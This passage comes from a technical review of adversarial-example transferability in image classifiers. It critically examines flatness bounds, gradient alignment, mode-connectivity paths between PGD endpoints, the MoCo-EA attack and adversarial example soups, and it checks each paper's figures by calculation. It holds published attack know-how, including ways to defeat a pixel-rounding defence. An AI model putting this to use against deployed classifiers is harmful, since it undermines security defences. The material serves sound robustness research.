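- 2‖δ‖² Σ|H_ii|, which contains the diagonal entries of the surrogate's input Hessian at the endpoint.

The number C lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how images are distributed. The theorem assumes that the density of natural images is bounded and has a bounded gradient, and that a perturbed image is never more probable than the clean one. It also assumes that the attack loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target, and that the surrogate is a ReLU network.

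Fan and colleagues conclude that flat adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer better, because a point can have a small slope but a large second derivative. Their example is the function sin(x²), which has peaks of height 1 at x values of about 1.25 and 2.80. The slope is zero at both peaks, but the curvature is about 6.3 at the first and 31.4 at the second, so an attacker who checks only the slope can't tell which is sharper.

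This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of flatness. Fan and colleagues use the word for the slope at the endpoint, but curvature is also a common measure of sharpness, and the bound shrinks when either falls. If flatness also includes low curvature, the theorem is an argument for flat endpoints, though a flat endpoint does not guarantee transfer if the models differ.

Fan and colleagues' attack penalises the average gradient norm at ten random neighbours of the endpoint, so it searches for a flat region. Its better transfer, with 93.5% success from ResNet-50 to ViT compared with 62.6% for RAP, therefore isn't evidence against the idea that flatness helps transfer. Fan and colleagues contrast their attack with earlier ones that penalise the gradient only at the endpoint, but PGN, an earlier attack, also computes its penalty at random neighbours.

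The theorem is also not very informative for perturbations of the usual size. It requires ‖δ‖² to be small, but a perturbation that changes every value of a 299 × 299 image by 16/255 has a squared ℓ2 norm of about 1,056. Even a slope of 0.1 then adds more than 10 to the bound on the squared difference between the two losses, which allows them to differ by more than 3.

A second inequality in the paper is meant to turn the result into a guarantee for the target. In this inequality, the target's squared loss is at least |L(a)² − K|, where L(a) is the surrogate's loss and K is the bound on D(a)². This doesn't follow. If the surrogate's loss is 3, the target's is 2 and the bound is exact, then K = 1 and the inequality requires 4 to be at least 8. For a single image, a correct lower bound on the target's loss is L(a) − √K, which is 2 in this example.

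### A bound with model discrepancy

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* takes another approach. It imagines that the attacker's K surrogates are random draws from one distribution of models and that the target comes from another. The risk of a perturbation is its average loss from the attacker's point of view, so a high risk means that the attack tends to fail. With high probability,

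target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + discrepancy/c₁ + c₂r + sampling error.

The surrogate risk is the average over the K models. Sharpness is the largest increase in that risk within an ℓ2 radius ρ of the perturbed image. The discrepancy measures how differently the two distributions of models respond to perturbations that work well on the surrogates, meaning those with a surrogate risk of at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ control a trade-off between the terms.

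In the simplest version, the risk lies between 0 and 1 and the term c₂r disappears. With c₁ = 1, the discrepancy is the largest gap between target and surrogate risk for any perturbation that works well on the surrogates. Suppose the surrogate risk is 0.05, the sharpness is 0.10 and the discrepancy is 0.50. The bound is then 0.65, leaving out the sampling error. A perfectly flat endpoint with the same surrogate risk would lower the bound only to 0.55, while a better choice of surrogates could lower it much further.

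The sampling error makes the bound uninformative in practice. This term has K − 1 in its denominator, so the bound is undefined for a single surrogate, which is the usual setting for claims about PGD. With four surrogates, a 299 × 299 image and a radius ρ equal to the attack budget, the sampling error is about 125, although no risk can exceed 1. Reducing it to 1 would require roughly 47,000 surrogates. A larger radius reduces the sampling error but increases sharpness.

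The theorem still gives a reasonable list of things to control, but it sets only an upper limit on the risk. A sharp endpoint has a weaker guarantee, but it may still transfer well.

### Explanations that don't need sharp peaks

Two models can disagree about the best direction even when neither loss has a peak. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues (2019) relate transfer to gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients. For a small ℓ2 step along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

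ε‖g_T‖ cos θ,

where g_T is the target's gradient and θ is the angle. The size of g_T indicates how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and cos θ is the share of the best possible gain that the surrogate's direction achieves.

The linear example with weights (2, −3, 6) shows the effect. The ℓ2 endpoint with a budget of 0.1 lowers the surrogate's margin by 0.70. The same perturbation lowers the margin by 0.51 on a target with weights (3, −6, 2), but raises it by 0.17 on a target with weights (6, 2, −3), making the correct label safer. All three models are equally steep and have no curvature. Displacing a linear function only adds a constant, so a displacement can't turn one of these models into another.

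Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates, whose loss varies less across training sets, tend to produce perturbations that transfer better. This variability is a property of the whole surrogate, not of a single endpoint.

A related explanation for poor transfer is that the surrogate's gradients are rough. Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that small-scale irregularities in the surrogate's loss make its gradient a poor guide to the target's. To reduce this effect, they average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The irregularities can misdirect the search from the first step, so transfer may suffer long before the search reaches its endpoint. This explanation fits the finding that averaging over neighbours accounts for most of PGN's advantage.

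Zhang and colleagues instead blame deceptive flatness for overfitting to the surrogate, and argue that uniformly small gradients are what matters. But small gradients also make the surrogate's loss smoother along the attack's path, so their method's better transfer could come from either a flatter endpoint or a better search direction.

The oldest explanation for poor transfer is the number of attack steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) found that multi-step attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong et al., 2018), which introduced MI-FGSM, argued that iterated attacks settle in poor local maxima and overfit the surrogate. An attack can overfit in this way without ending at a sharp peak.

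In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) found that simple targeted attacks that looked weak after a few steps transferred much better after several hundred, especially with the logit loss. Many earlier comparisons had stopped before the attacks converged. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more steps simply carried the search further into sharp peaks specific to the surrogate. For the untargeted attacks that Fan and colleagues tested, doubling the steps from 10 to 20 changed the results by less than one percentage point.

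These findings show that more optimisation on the surrogate isn't harmful in itself, but they don't rule out overfitting. The attacks that Zhao and colleagues studied also transform the image at random during the search, which may prevent the overfitting that hurts plain PGD.

### One endpoint, several targets

In the LGV experiments, perturbations from the original ResNet-50 surrogate fooled another ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images, DenseNet-201 on 17.5% and Inception-v3 on only 5.3%. Sharpness on the surrogate can't explain these differences alone, because the perturbations, and therefore their sharpness, were the same for every target. The displacement argument can explain them only if the displacement is larger for less similar networks, which makes the difference between models part of the explanation.

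*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that plain PGD attacks transfer between related models trained to resist attack, even though PGD does nothing to avoid sharp maxima. Large perturbations and images that a model already misclassifies cannot explain this transfer, because the study used a small perturbation budget and excluded such images.

If PGD endpoints are sharp on these systems, their sharpness doesn't prevent transfer. Supporters of the displacement argument can reply that related systems have nearly the same loss, so even a narrow peak stays in place, or that robust training has made the loss smoother. Gradient alignment predicts the same result without relying on peaks, since models with similar training are likely to have similar gradients. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that PGD's failure to transfer depends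 on the pair of models, not just on the endpoints.

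## Joining two endpoints by a path that still fools the model

Two PGD runs on the same image usually end far apart. A path between their endpoints δ₁ and δ₂ is a continuous curve of perturbations δ(t) with δ(0) = δ₁ and δ(1) = δ₂. If every perturbation on the path fools the model, both endpoints belong to one connected region of misclassified images, even if each is a separate peak of the attack loss.

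### The straight segment

The simplest path is the straight segment

δ(t) = (1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂.

It never leaves the ε-ball, because the triangle inequality gives

‖δ(t)‖p ≤ (1 − t)‖δ₁‖p + t‖δ₂‖p ≤ (1 − t)ε + tε = ε.

Every point on the segment also stays within the pixel limits, since a weighted average of two values between 0 and 1 is itself between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore use any point on the segment without projecting or clipping it.

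Mądry and colleagues examined the loss along the line segments between the maxima their restarts found. The loss was convex along each segment and lower in the middle than at the ends by a constant factor. Even so, it was considerably higher on the whole segment than at a random point in the ball.

The convex shape agrees with the earlier result that the cross-entropy of a ReLU network is convex inside a linear region. The size of the perturbation may also contribute. If two perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm and are at right angles, as the restarts suggest, their midpoint has 1/√2, or about 71%, of that norm.

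The loss can fall between the endpoints without restoring the correct label. With ten classes, any loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, so if the loss is 9 at both ends and falls to a low of 4.5 in the middle, the whole segment fools the model. Endpoints on an adversarially trained network have much lower losses, so halving the loss there could restore the correct label.

### Low-loss paths between images

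Researchers first studied such paths between networks. They found that simple curves of low training loss connect the weights from separate training runs, and they named this property mode connectivity. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the network fixed and looked for paths between images along which the cross-entropy loss for one chosen class stays low. A targeted attacker maximises the negative of this loss, so a barrier of high loss on their paths is a dip in the attack loss.

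Their main experiment uses GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Let A and C be two photographs of the same class, each with a loss of about 0.0001 or less. The method has three steps:

1. Evaluate 1,000 points on the segment from A to C, and let B be the one with the highest loss.
2. Adjust B for 1,024 steps to lower its loss, moving only at right angles to the segment. Penalties discourage large changes and rough pixel patterns. The result is B′.
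3. Join A to B′ and B′ to C by straight segments.

One round was enough to keep the loss below 0.001 on the new path. B′ looked almost the same as B. The largest pixel change was 1–5% of the image's largest pixel value. Vrabel and colleagues point out that the search for B′ resembles the search for an adversarial example. The bend in the path is a small perturbation that pushes the image into the desired class, so the result partly reflects how easily small changes alter the network's output.

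Paths from natural to adversarial images were more complicated. In one example, endpoint A was a photograph of a golf ball, and the other endpoint was a photograph of a revolver, perturbed so that the network labeled it "golf ball". After one round, both halves of the new path still had barriers well above 0.001, and removing them took further rounds.

Vrabel and colleagues also compared barriers on the original straight segments for 5,000 pairs of each kind. The gap in the table is the highest loss on the segment minus the loss at its worse end.

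| Pair | Highest loss, mean | Highest loss, median | Gap, mean | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Natural and adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

They suggest that adversarial images lie closer to the edge of the low-loss region because those images started as images of another class. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the natural pairs show two objects of the same class and the mixed pairs show objects of different classes. Halfway between the golf ball and the revolver, the image blends both objects, and the perturbation has only half its strength.

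The shape of the loss along the segment can help detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector built mainly on these loss curves was right 93.7% of the time for the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 86.8% for the best of five earlier detectors. For untargeted PGD it reached 91.8%, below the best earlier result of 98.3%. Vrabel and colleagues attribute the difference to a less distinct barrier, since untargeted PGD doesn't aim for a particular wrong class. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

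### Why high dimensions might connect everything

Vrabel and colleagues also found low-loss paths between synthetic images in an untrained network, and they suspect that geometry alone explains the paths. Their argument borrows from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells of a grid form long connected chains. They divide the space of images into tiny cubes and label each cube by the network's output there. A path connects two images with similar outputs if a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label joins their cubes.

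Chains become easier to form as the number of dimensions grows. A square cell in the plane shares an edge with four others, while a cube in the space of CIFAR-10 images shares a face with 6,144. If each neighbour has a 1% chance of having the right label, the square has on average 0.04 neighbours with that label and the cube has about 61.

This calculation treats the labels as independent, although neighbouring images produce strongly correlated outputs. Vrabel and colleagues expect the correlation to make connections more likely, but they present the result as a conjecture with a proof sketch. The conjecture applies to networks with random weights and doesn't confine the path to an ε-ball. The path experiments penalise large changes but set no fixed limit on them. Two PGD endpoints could therefore have a path between them in the full space of images but none inside the ball.

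### Bending the segment

Kim and colleagues look for paths inside the ball. They take two PGD endpoints that both fool the model and join them by a quadratic Bézier curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂.

The curve runs from δ₁ to δ₂. The control point δ_c pulls the curve to one side but generally doesn't lie on it. At t = 0.5, the curve is halfway between δ_c and the midpoint of the endpoints. Moving the control point by v moves the curve by 2t(1 − t)v, which is v/2 in the middle and close to zero near the ends.

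The search starts with δ_c at the midpoint (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, which makes the curve identical to the straight segment. It then adjusts δ_c to maximise the average attack loss along the curve,

average over t of L(f(x + Π[B(t)]), y),

where Π is the projection onto the ε-ball. The endpoints stay fixed, so δ_c is all that the attacker optimises.

Each step draws 20 random values of t, projects the corresponding points onto the ball and averages their losses. It then updates δ_c with Adam, an optimiser that scales the change in each coordinate according to the recent size of its gradient. After 30 steps, Kim and colleagues test 50 evenly spaced points from t = 0.02 to t = 0.98 and count how many fool the model.

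The weights (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t² add up to one, so if the control point δ_c is in the ball, the whole curve is too, by the triangle inequality. The method doesn't require δ_c to be in the ball, because it projects the points of the curve but never the control point.

### A curve in two dimensions

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the ℓ2 budget is 1, and the pixel limits can be ignored. Let the attack loss at the perturbation (u, v) be u⁴ + v⁴, and let the model give a wrong label wherever the loss exceeds 0.3. PGD has found the endpoints δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), which are at right angles. Both have a loss of 1 and are local maxima within the ball.

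On the straight segment, the loss is (1 − t)⁴ + t⁴, which is convex and falls to 0.125 at the midpoint. The model gives the correct label between about t = 0.26 and t = 0.74, so only about half of the segment fools it.

The control point starts at (0.5, 0.5). At t = 0.5, the gradient of the loss is (0.5, 0.5), which pulls the control point outward along the diagonal. The pulls from t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 add up to the same direction. Suppose a few steps take the control point to (1, 1), outside the ball. The curve is then

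B(t) = (1 − t², 2t − t²).

| t | Segment | Loss | Curve before projection | Curve after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.32 | (0.94, 0.44) | (0.91, 0.42) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.13 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.32 | (0.44, 0.94) | (0.42, 0.91) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

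The squared norm of B(t) is 1 + 2t²(1 − t)², so the curve never goes inside the unit circle, and the projection places all of it on the circle. Every point on the projected curve fools the model, with a loss of at least 0.5. The projected curve uses the full budget, while the straight segment passes through the inside of the ball and uses less. The loss still dips between the endpoints, so they remain separate peaks.

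### One image or two

Kim and colleagues build curves in three settings. In the first, both endpoints, δ₁ and δ₂, come from PGD runs on the same image. In the second, they come from two images of the same class, and in the third, from two images of different classes. With two images, the curve should fool the model on both, so they choose the control point to maximise the average of the two images' losses.

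Each setting has 25 cases, which use cats and dogs on CIFAR-10 and Egyptian cats and Labrador retrievers on ImageNet. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues also tested the straight segment between the endpoints. The table gives the average share of points on each path that fooled the model on the one image or on both.

| Images | ℓ∞, curve | ℓ∞, segment | ℓ2, curve | ℓ2, segment | ℓ1, curve | ℓ1, segment |
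|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Two, same class | 98.9% | 35.0% | 98.6% | 37.4% | 99.7% | 29.0% |
| Two, different classes | 99.0% | 33.5% | 98.6% | 35.1% | 99.8% | 11.8% |

For one image, the straight segment between the endpoints already fools the model everywhere under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and almost everywhere under ℓ1. Interpolation is therefore enough in this setting, although Kim and colleagues write that connectivity is "not a trivial consequence of interpolation". Their curve may raise the loss in the middle of the path, but the connectivity figures measure only how often the label is wrong.

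With two images, the curve does much better than the segment, but each endpoint of the segment usually fails to fool the model on one of the images. PGD computed each endpoint for only one image, and on ImageNet such an endpoint fools the model on other images about 1% of the time.

Points on the segment almost always fool the model on at least one of the two images. For two images of the same class under ℓ∞, 66.9% of the points fool it on the first image, 68.0% on the second and 35.0% on both, so 66.9 + 68.0 − 35.0 = 99.9% fool it on at least one. For images of different classes, the share is 100%. The simplest reading is that each endpoint's effect on its own image lasts about two thirds of the way to the other endpoint, so the two effects overlap in the middle third.

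On CIFAR-10, the curve fooled the model on both images at 94.9–97.0% of its points under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Under ℓ1, the average was 62.3% for two images of the same class, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points across pairs. The standard deviation would be about 48 points if the curve worked completely for some pairs and not at all for the others, so most pairs were probably close to one extreme or the other. For images of different classes, the average was 77.9% and the standard deviation was 38.4 points, which suggests a similar split.

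### How far the control point travels

The ImageNet curves for two images succeed surprisingly close to their ends. Under ℓ∞, same-class curves fail at only 1.1% of their 50 test points, or about one point for every two curves. At t = 0.02, the control point has a weight of just 0.039. If the control point were inside the ball, no pixel of the perturbation at t = 0.02 could differ from δ₁ by more than about 0.08ε. A change that small is unlikely to make a perturbation that fails on the second image succeed.

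The control point therefore probably lies far outside the ball, which the optimiser's settings allow. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can change each value by about 0.01 per step, or about 0.3 in 30 steps. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, or about 0.016, so the control point could move by up to 19 times the budget. At t = 0.02, this would shift the curve by up to 0.75ε.

Projection would then move much of the curve onto the boundary of the ball. Suppose every value of δ_c reached +0.3 or −0.3. Between about t = 0.06 and t = 0.94, every value of the curve would exceed its limit, and projection would set it to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding value of δ_c. Nearly nine tenths of the path would therefore be a single corner of the ball, whatever the endpoints were.

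This is an extreme case, because the gradients of many values change sign during the search or vanish once the projection holds those values at their limits. The path would still be continuous and join the two endpoints, but the 50 test points might include far fewer than 50 different perturbations. A success rate of 98.9% could then mean mainly that the search found one perturbation that works on both images and a short path to it from each endpoint.

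### The argument from linear regions

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues offer an intuition for why such paths exist in ReLU networks. Each of the linear regions described earlier is convex. Two perturbations in the same region are connected if the path between them stays in the region's misclassified part. Neighbouring regions share a face, and the network's output is continuous across it, so if a point on the face is clearly misclassified, points just across it are too. A chain of such crossings could extend a misclassified area through many regions, and the control point can bend the path to follow it.

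If two perturbations lie in the same linear region of the model and lead to the same wrong class, every point on the straight line between them also leads to that class. This is because the class's lead over any other is linear in the region, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive in between. If the perturbations lead to different wrong classes, the correct class can win in between. For example, suppose the correct class always scores 0 and two wrong classes have the linear scores 2u − 1 and −2u − 1, where u is the change in a pixel. The model is then wrong at u = 1 and u = −1 but right at u = 0.

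The second step shows how a misclassified area can continue across a face, but it doesn't show that two given endpoints belong to the same area, because a band of correctly classified points could separate them. Kim and colleagues call the argument an intuition, not a formal proof, and leave non-ReLU networks to future work. Their ImageNet classifier is a vision transformer, so the intuition doesn't cover the ImageNet results in the table.

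### An evolutionary search with curves

Kim and colleagues use the curves in an attack named MoCo-EA, short for Mode Connectivity Evolutionary Attack. An evolutionary attack keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly combines the better ones, the parents, into new ones. In the traditional version, a child takes each pixel value from one of its two parents at random. This mixing can break up the pattern that made each parent effective. MoCo-EA instead takes the children from a Bézier curve between the parents:

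1. Draw 30 perturbations from the ε-ball and rank them. Those that fool the model come first, and the rest follow in order of how little confidence the model has in the correct class.
2. Stop if the best candidate fools the model.
3. Choose 15 pairs of parents, favouring higher ranks.
4. Join each pair by a curve and adjust its control point for five gradient steps, using the losses at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
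5. Take the best sampled point from each half of the curve as a child, and sometimes add a little random noise.
6. Keep the best of the old population, fill the other places with the best children, and return to line 2.

The attacker needs full access to the model, because the fourth line uses gradients. One full generation takes 345 forward passes and 225 backward passes. The traditional version takes 30 forward passes and no backward passes, and a 40-step PGD run takes about 40 of each.

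The next table compares the two evolutionary attacks on models without a defence. The number of forward passes is an average per image.

| Data and norm | Traditional, success | Forward passes | MoCo-EA, success | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 12,329 | 100% | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 6.7% | 28,052 | 100% | 513 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 16,446 | 100% | 375 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 13.3% | 26,103 | 100% | 375 |

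MoCo-EA also took less time, at 5 seconds per image for ImageNet under ℓ∞ compared with 95 for the traditional attack. However, the traditional attack uses no gradients, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a curve. A fairer baseline would use the same 225 backward passes on the parents directly.

The ImageNet figures suggest that the attack succeeds mainly through its gradient steps. Every image took 375 forward passes (the standard deviation is zero), which equals one full generation plus the evaluation of 30 new candidates. Every image therefore needed exactly one round of crossover. With random starting candidates, this round is more like 15 short gradient attacks than a long evolutionary search. On an undefended model, plain PGD also succeeds on nearly every image, with far fewer passes.

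### Comparison with PGD and AutoAttack

As a harder test, Kim and colleagues attacked a publicly available ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained to resist attack, using the 8,703 CIFAR-10 test images that it classifies correctly. They compared MoCo-EA with PGD, MI-FGSM, AutoAttack and a later adaptive version of AutoAttack. AutoAttack is an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks that RobustBench uses for its leaderboard.

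| Attack | Success on the robust model |
|---|---|
| PGD | 39.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.7% |
| AutoAttack | 40.3% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 39.1% |
| MoCo-EA | 40.5% |

MoCo-EA fooled the model on about 80 more images than PGD and about 17 more than AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues call the gain over AutoAttack modest and say that MoCo-EA isn't meant to replace gradient attacks.

The paper doesn't report how much computation MoCo-EA used in this test, which matters for the comparison with PGD. When MoCo-EA fails on an image, it runs for the maximum number of generations. The traditional attack had a limit of 1,000 generations. With the same limit, MoCo-EA would need 225,000 backward passes for each failed image, enough for more than 5,000 PGD restarts.

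The starting population could also explain MoCo-EA's lead over PGD. The pseudocode's description allows either random perturbations or PGD endpoints, and Kim and colleagues don't specify which they used on the robust model. If they used PGD endpoints, MoCo-EA already had the best of 30 PGD runs before it used any curves.

AutoAttack beats PGD by only 0.7 points, although Croce and Hein gained an average of four points or more just by replacing cross-entropy with another loss. The gap varies between models, so the small lead doesn't prove that anything went wrong. But a 0.2-point lead over AutoAttack could disappear if AutoAttack wasn't run at full strength.

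Kim and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. MoCo-EA succeeded on 47% of them, compared with 38% for both PGD and AutoAttack and 43% for adaptive AutoAttack. The lead over the best baseline is larger here, but it is only four images.

### The test with rounded pixel values

MoCo-EA's largest lead is against a defence that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification. With this defence, the CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 7,510 of the 10,000 test images. The ImageNet test again used 100 images.

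| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 17% |
| MI-FGSM | 13.3% | 17% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 17% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 12.8% | 16% |
| MoCo-EA | 53.8% | 32% |

As with the 16-level rounding described earlier, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the model is still vulnerable. The rounding thresholds are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push about 31% of uniformly distributed values across a threshold. Each crossing changes the classifier's input by 0.2 (51/255), which is more than six times the budget.

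Kim and colleagues don't mention adapting any of the baselines to this defence. Without a usable gradient, PGD probably succeeds only where its random start already fools the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced a standard adaptation, which keeps the rounding when evaluating the model but ignores it when computing the gradient. This would give PGD a usable direction again, which the attacker could compute because the test assumes full access to the model.

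AutoAttack's result on CIFAR-10 is especially hard to explain. It fooled the model on none of the 7,510 images, even though its black-box part doesn't need gradients. PGD succeeded on 13.5% despite having no useful gradient. A fault in how AutoAttack was run seems more likely than the model being that robust.

The missing gradient also affects MoCo-EA. If it computes gradients through the same rounding, the control point never leaves the midpoint, and every curve remains a straight segment. Crossover then tries several weighted averages of two parents and keeps the best. MoCo-EA can still make progress because it ranks candidates by the model's confidence, which needs no gradient. Its 40-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-10 supports searching without gradients when gradients are useless, but it isn't evidence that bending the path helps.

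## Whether points between endpoints transfer better than the endpoints

Kim and colleagues report that points along their curves transfer better to unseen images than the endpoints the curves join. They build each curve on one or two images, add perturbations from it to unseen images, and check whether the same classifier misclassifies them. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with curves built on a single image, the endpoints fool the classifier on 20.3% of unseen images, and perturbations from the curve fool it on 34.7%.

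These two figures measure success differently. The 20.3% is the average of the two endpoints' separate success rates. For the 34.7%, an image counts as fooled if any of 50 points on the curve fools the model. Fifty attempts will usually fool more images than one, even if no single attempt is better than an endpoint.

### One point against one point

Kim and colleagues also give the average number of successful points per unseen image, which allows a fairer comparison. In the case above it is 12.7 out of 50, so the average point fools the classifier on 25.4% of images. The table shows the same calculation for all the CIFAR-10 results.

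| Curve built on | Norm | Average endpoint | Any of 50 points | Average point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | ℓ∞ | 20.3% | 34.7% | 25.4% |
| One image | ℓ2 | 6.5% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| One image | ℓ1 | 4.5% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| Two, same class | ℓ∞ | 20.4% | 39.7% | 29.2% |
| Two, same class | ℓ2 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| Two, same class | ℓ1 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Two, different classes | ℓ∞ | 22.0% | 38.2% | 27.8% |
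| Two, different classes | ℓ2 | 5.6% | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Two, different classes | ℓ1 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 4.8% |

For one image under ℓ∞, the advantage shrinks from 14.4 points to 5.1. That is probably more than chance, since success rates vary by only about 5 points between the 25 curves. Under ℓ2 the advantage is at most 0.7 points. The average could still hide a stretch that transfers well, because the paper doesn't give success rates by position along the curve.

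On ImageNet, both rates are close to zero. Each cell below gives the average endpoint's rate, then the average curve point's.

| Curve built on | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1.0%, 1.6% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 0.2%, 1.4% |
| Two, same class | 0.5%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 0.4% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| Two, different classes | 0.6%, 1.4% | 0.2%, 0.4% | 0.0%, 0.2% |

The endpoints do better in two of the nine cells. These differences mean little because the test was very small. For one image, the published means and standard deviations are consistent with 20 curves, each tested on ten unseen images. If so, the any-of-50 rate of 3.5% under ℓ∞ would be seven successes in 200 trials.

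### How many images the curve rescues

Kim and colleagues call an unseen image "rescued" if both endpoints fail on it but some point on the curve succeeds. For one CIFAR-10 image under ℓ∞, 8.6% of unseen images are rescued. The curve succeeds on 34.7% of them, so an attacker who tried both endpoints without the curve would succeed on at least 34.7 − 8.6 = 26.1%.

Of the 14.4-point gap between 20.3% and 34.7%, 5.8 points therefore come from counting a success by either endpoint instead of averaging over the two. In the ImageNet result for one image under ℓ2, this difference in counting explains the whole rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, because no point on the curve succeeds where both endpoints fail.

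Gaining the remaining 8.6 points requires adjusting the control point, which takes 30 steps with 20 points each, or 600 gradients. A PGD run takes 40, so the same computation could produce 15 more PGD endpoints, each of which might fool the classifier on a few images that the others miss. Kim and colleagues don't report how many images a set of 17 endpoints would cover.

Extra computation may also explain why the average point is somewhat better than an endpoint, since the average point comes from a longer search. Perturbation size may explain it too, because under ℓ∞ the projection can set many values of the curve to their limits, whereas a PGD endpoint may leave some values short of them. Under ℓ2, endpoints usually use the whole budget already, which fits the tiny gain there. Size explains the ℓ1 results less well, because ℓ1 endpoints should also use most of their budget, yet the average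 point still gains more than 2 points.

### Curves computed with more images

The gains are much larger when Kim and colleagues add auxiliary images to the objective. They keep the same endpoints but optimize the control point to raise the loss on up to 25 auxiliary images as well as the main image, giving each auxiliary image less weight. The auxiliary images belong to the same classes as the main ones and aren't in the test set.

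The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The paper reports the average point's performance as a number of images. These counts can be read as percentages because the other rates, averaged over five repetitions, are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 100 test images.

| Auxiliary images | One image: any point | One image: average point | Different classes: any point | Different classes: average point |
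|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 26.0 | 41.4% | 29.7 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 37.0 | 43.2% | 35.1 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 44.5 | 46.6% | 36.7 |
| 15 | 56.4% | 50.6 | 44.6% | 36.4 |
| 20 | 57.4% | 51.5 | 44.8% | 36.9 |
| 25 | 58.2% | 53.7 | 51.8% | 44.7 |

The average endpoint in the one-image case succeeds on 18.2% of the test images. A typical point on a curve built with 25 auxiliary images succeeds on nearly three times as many, so this improvement is not an artefact of counting.

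But the curve has seen 26 images and each endpoint only one. The missing control is PGD run on the same 26 images, with a single perturbation δ that maximises the same weighted average of losses:

maximise w_main · L(f(x + δ), y) + w_aux · Σ_j L(f(x_j + δ), y_j) over δ in the ε-ball.

This is a universal perturbation of the kind that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built from thousands of images, and it involves no path. If it also fooled the classifier on about 54% of unseen images, the curve would not have improved transfer. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain partly to auxiliary images pushing the path towards more universal directions.

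Judging by the table, the path may matter little here. Without auxiliary images, the average point works on 80% of the images that at least one point can fool, and with 25 auxiliary images it works on 92%. The 50 points therefore succeed on almost the same images, as expected if most of the curve were close to one universal perturbation. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that projection may collapse much of the curve onto a single corner of the ball.

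### What the test can say about flatness

Kim and colleagues hypothesise that the curve "traverses flatter, more universal regions of the loss landscape", but they don't measure sharpness along it. They infer flatness from the better transfer, which is what flatness is supposed to explain. The work they cite for the link between flatness and transfer concerns transfer to other models, not to other images.

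They also argue that requiring a high loss at many points keeps the curve away from sharp maxima. However, the objective only rewards a high loss along the curve. Suppose u and v are two pixel values and the attack loss is 5 − 1,000v², whatever the value of u. A path along the line v = 0 has a loss of 5 everywhere, but moving 0.05 to either side lowers the loss by 2.5. On real images, the loss can be level along a curve but fall steeply in thousands of other directions.

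### Averages of finished examples

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the closest like-for-like comparison across models in *Adversarial Example Soups*. They average several finished adversarial examples of the same image, pixel by pixel, and submit the average to the target model. The average is a single perturbed image, so it can be compared directly with a single endpoint. With two examples, it is the midpoint of the straight segment between two endpoints.

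The two-example test used an ensemble of four convolutional networks as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates on ten targets: four adversarially trained networks, five other defences and Swin. NI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. SIM uses several scaled copies of the image, and Admix mixes in images of other classes.

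| Pair of attacks | First attack | Second attack | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM | 35.9% | 36.3% | 44.0% |
| SIM and Admix | 66.5% | 68.9% | 73.5% |

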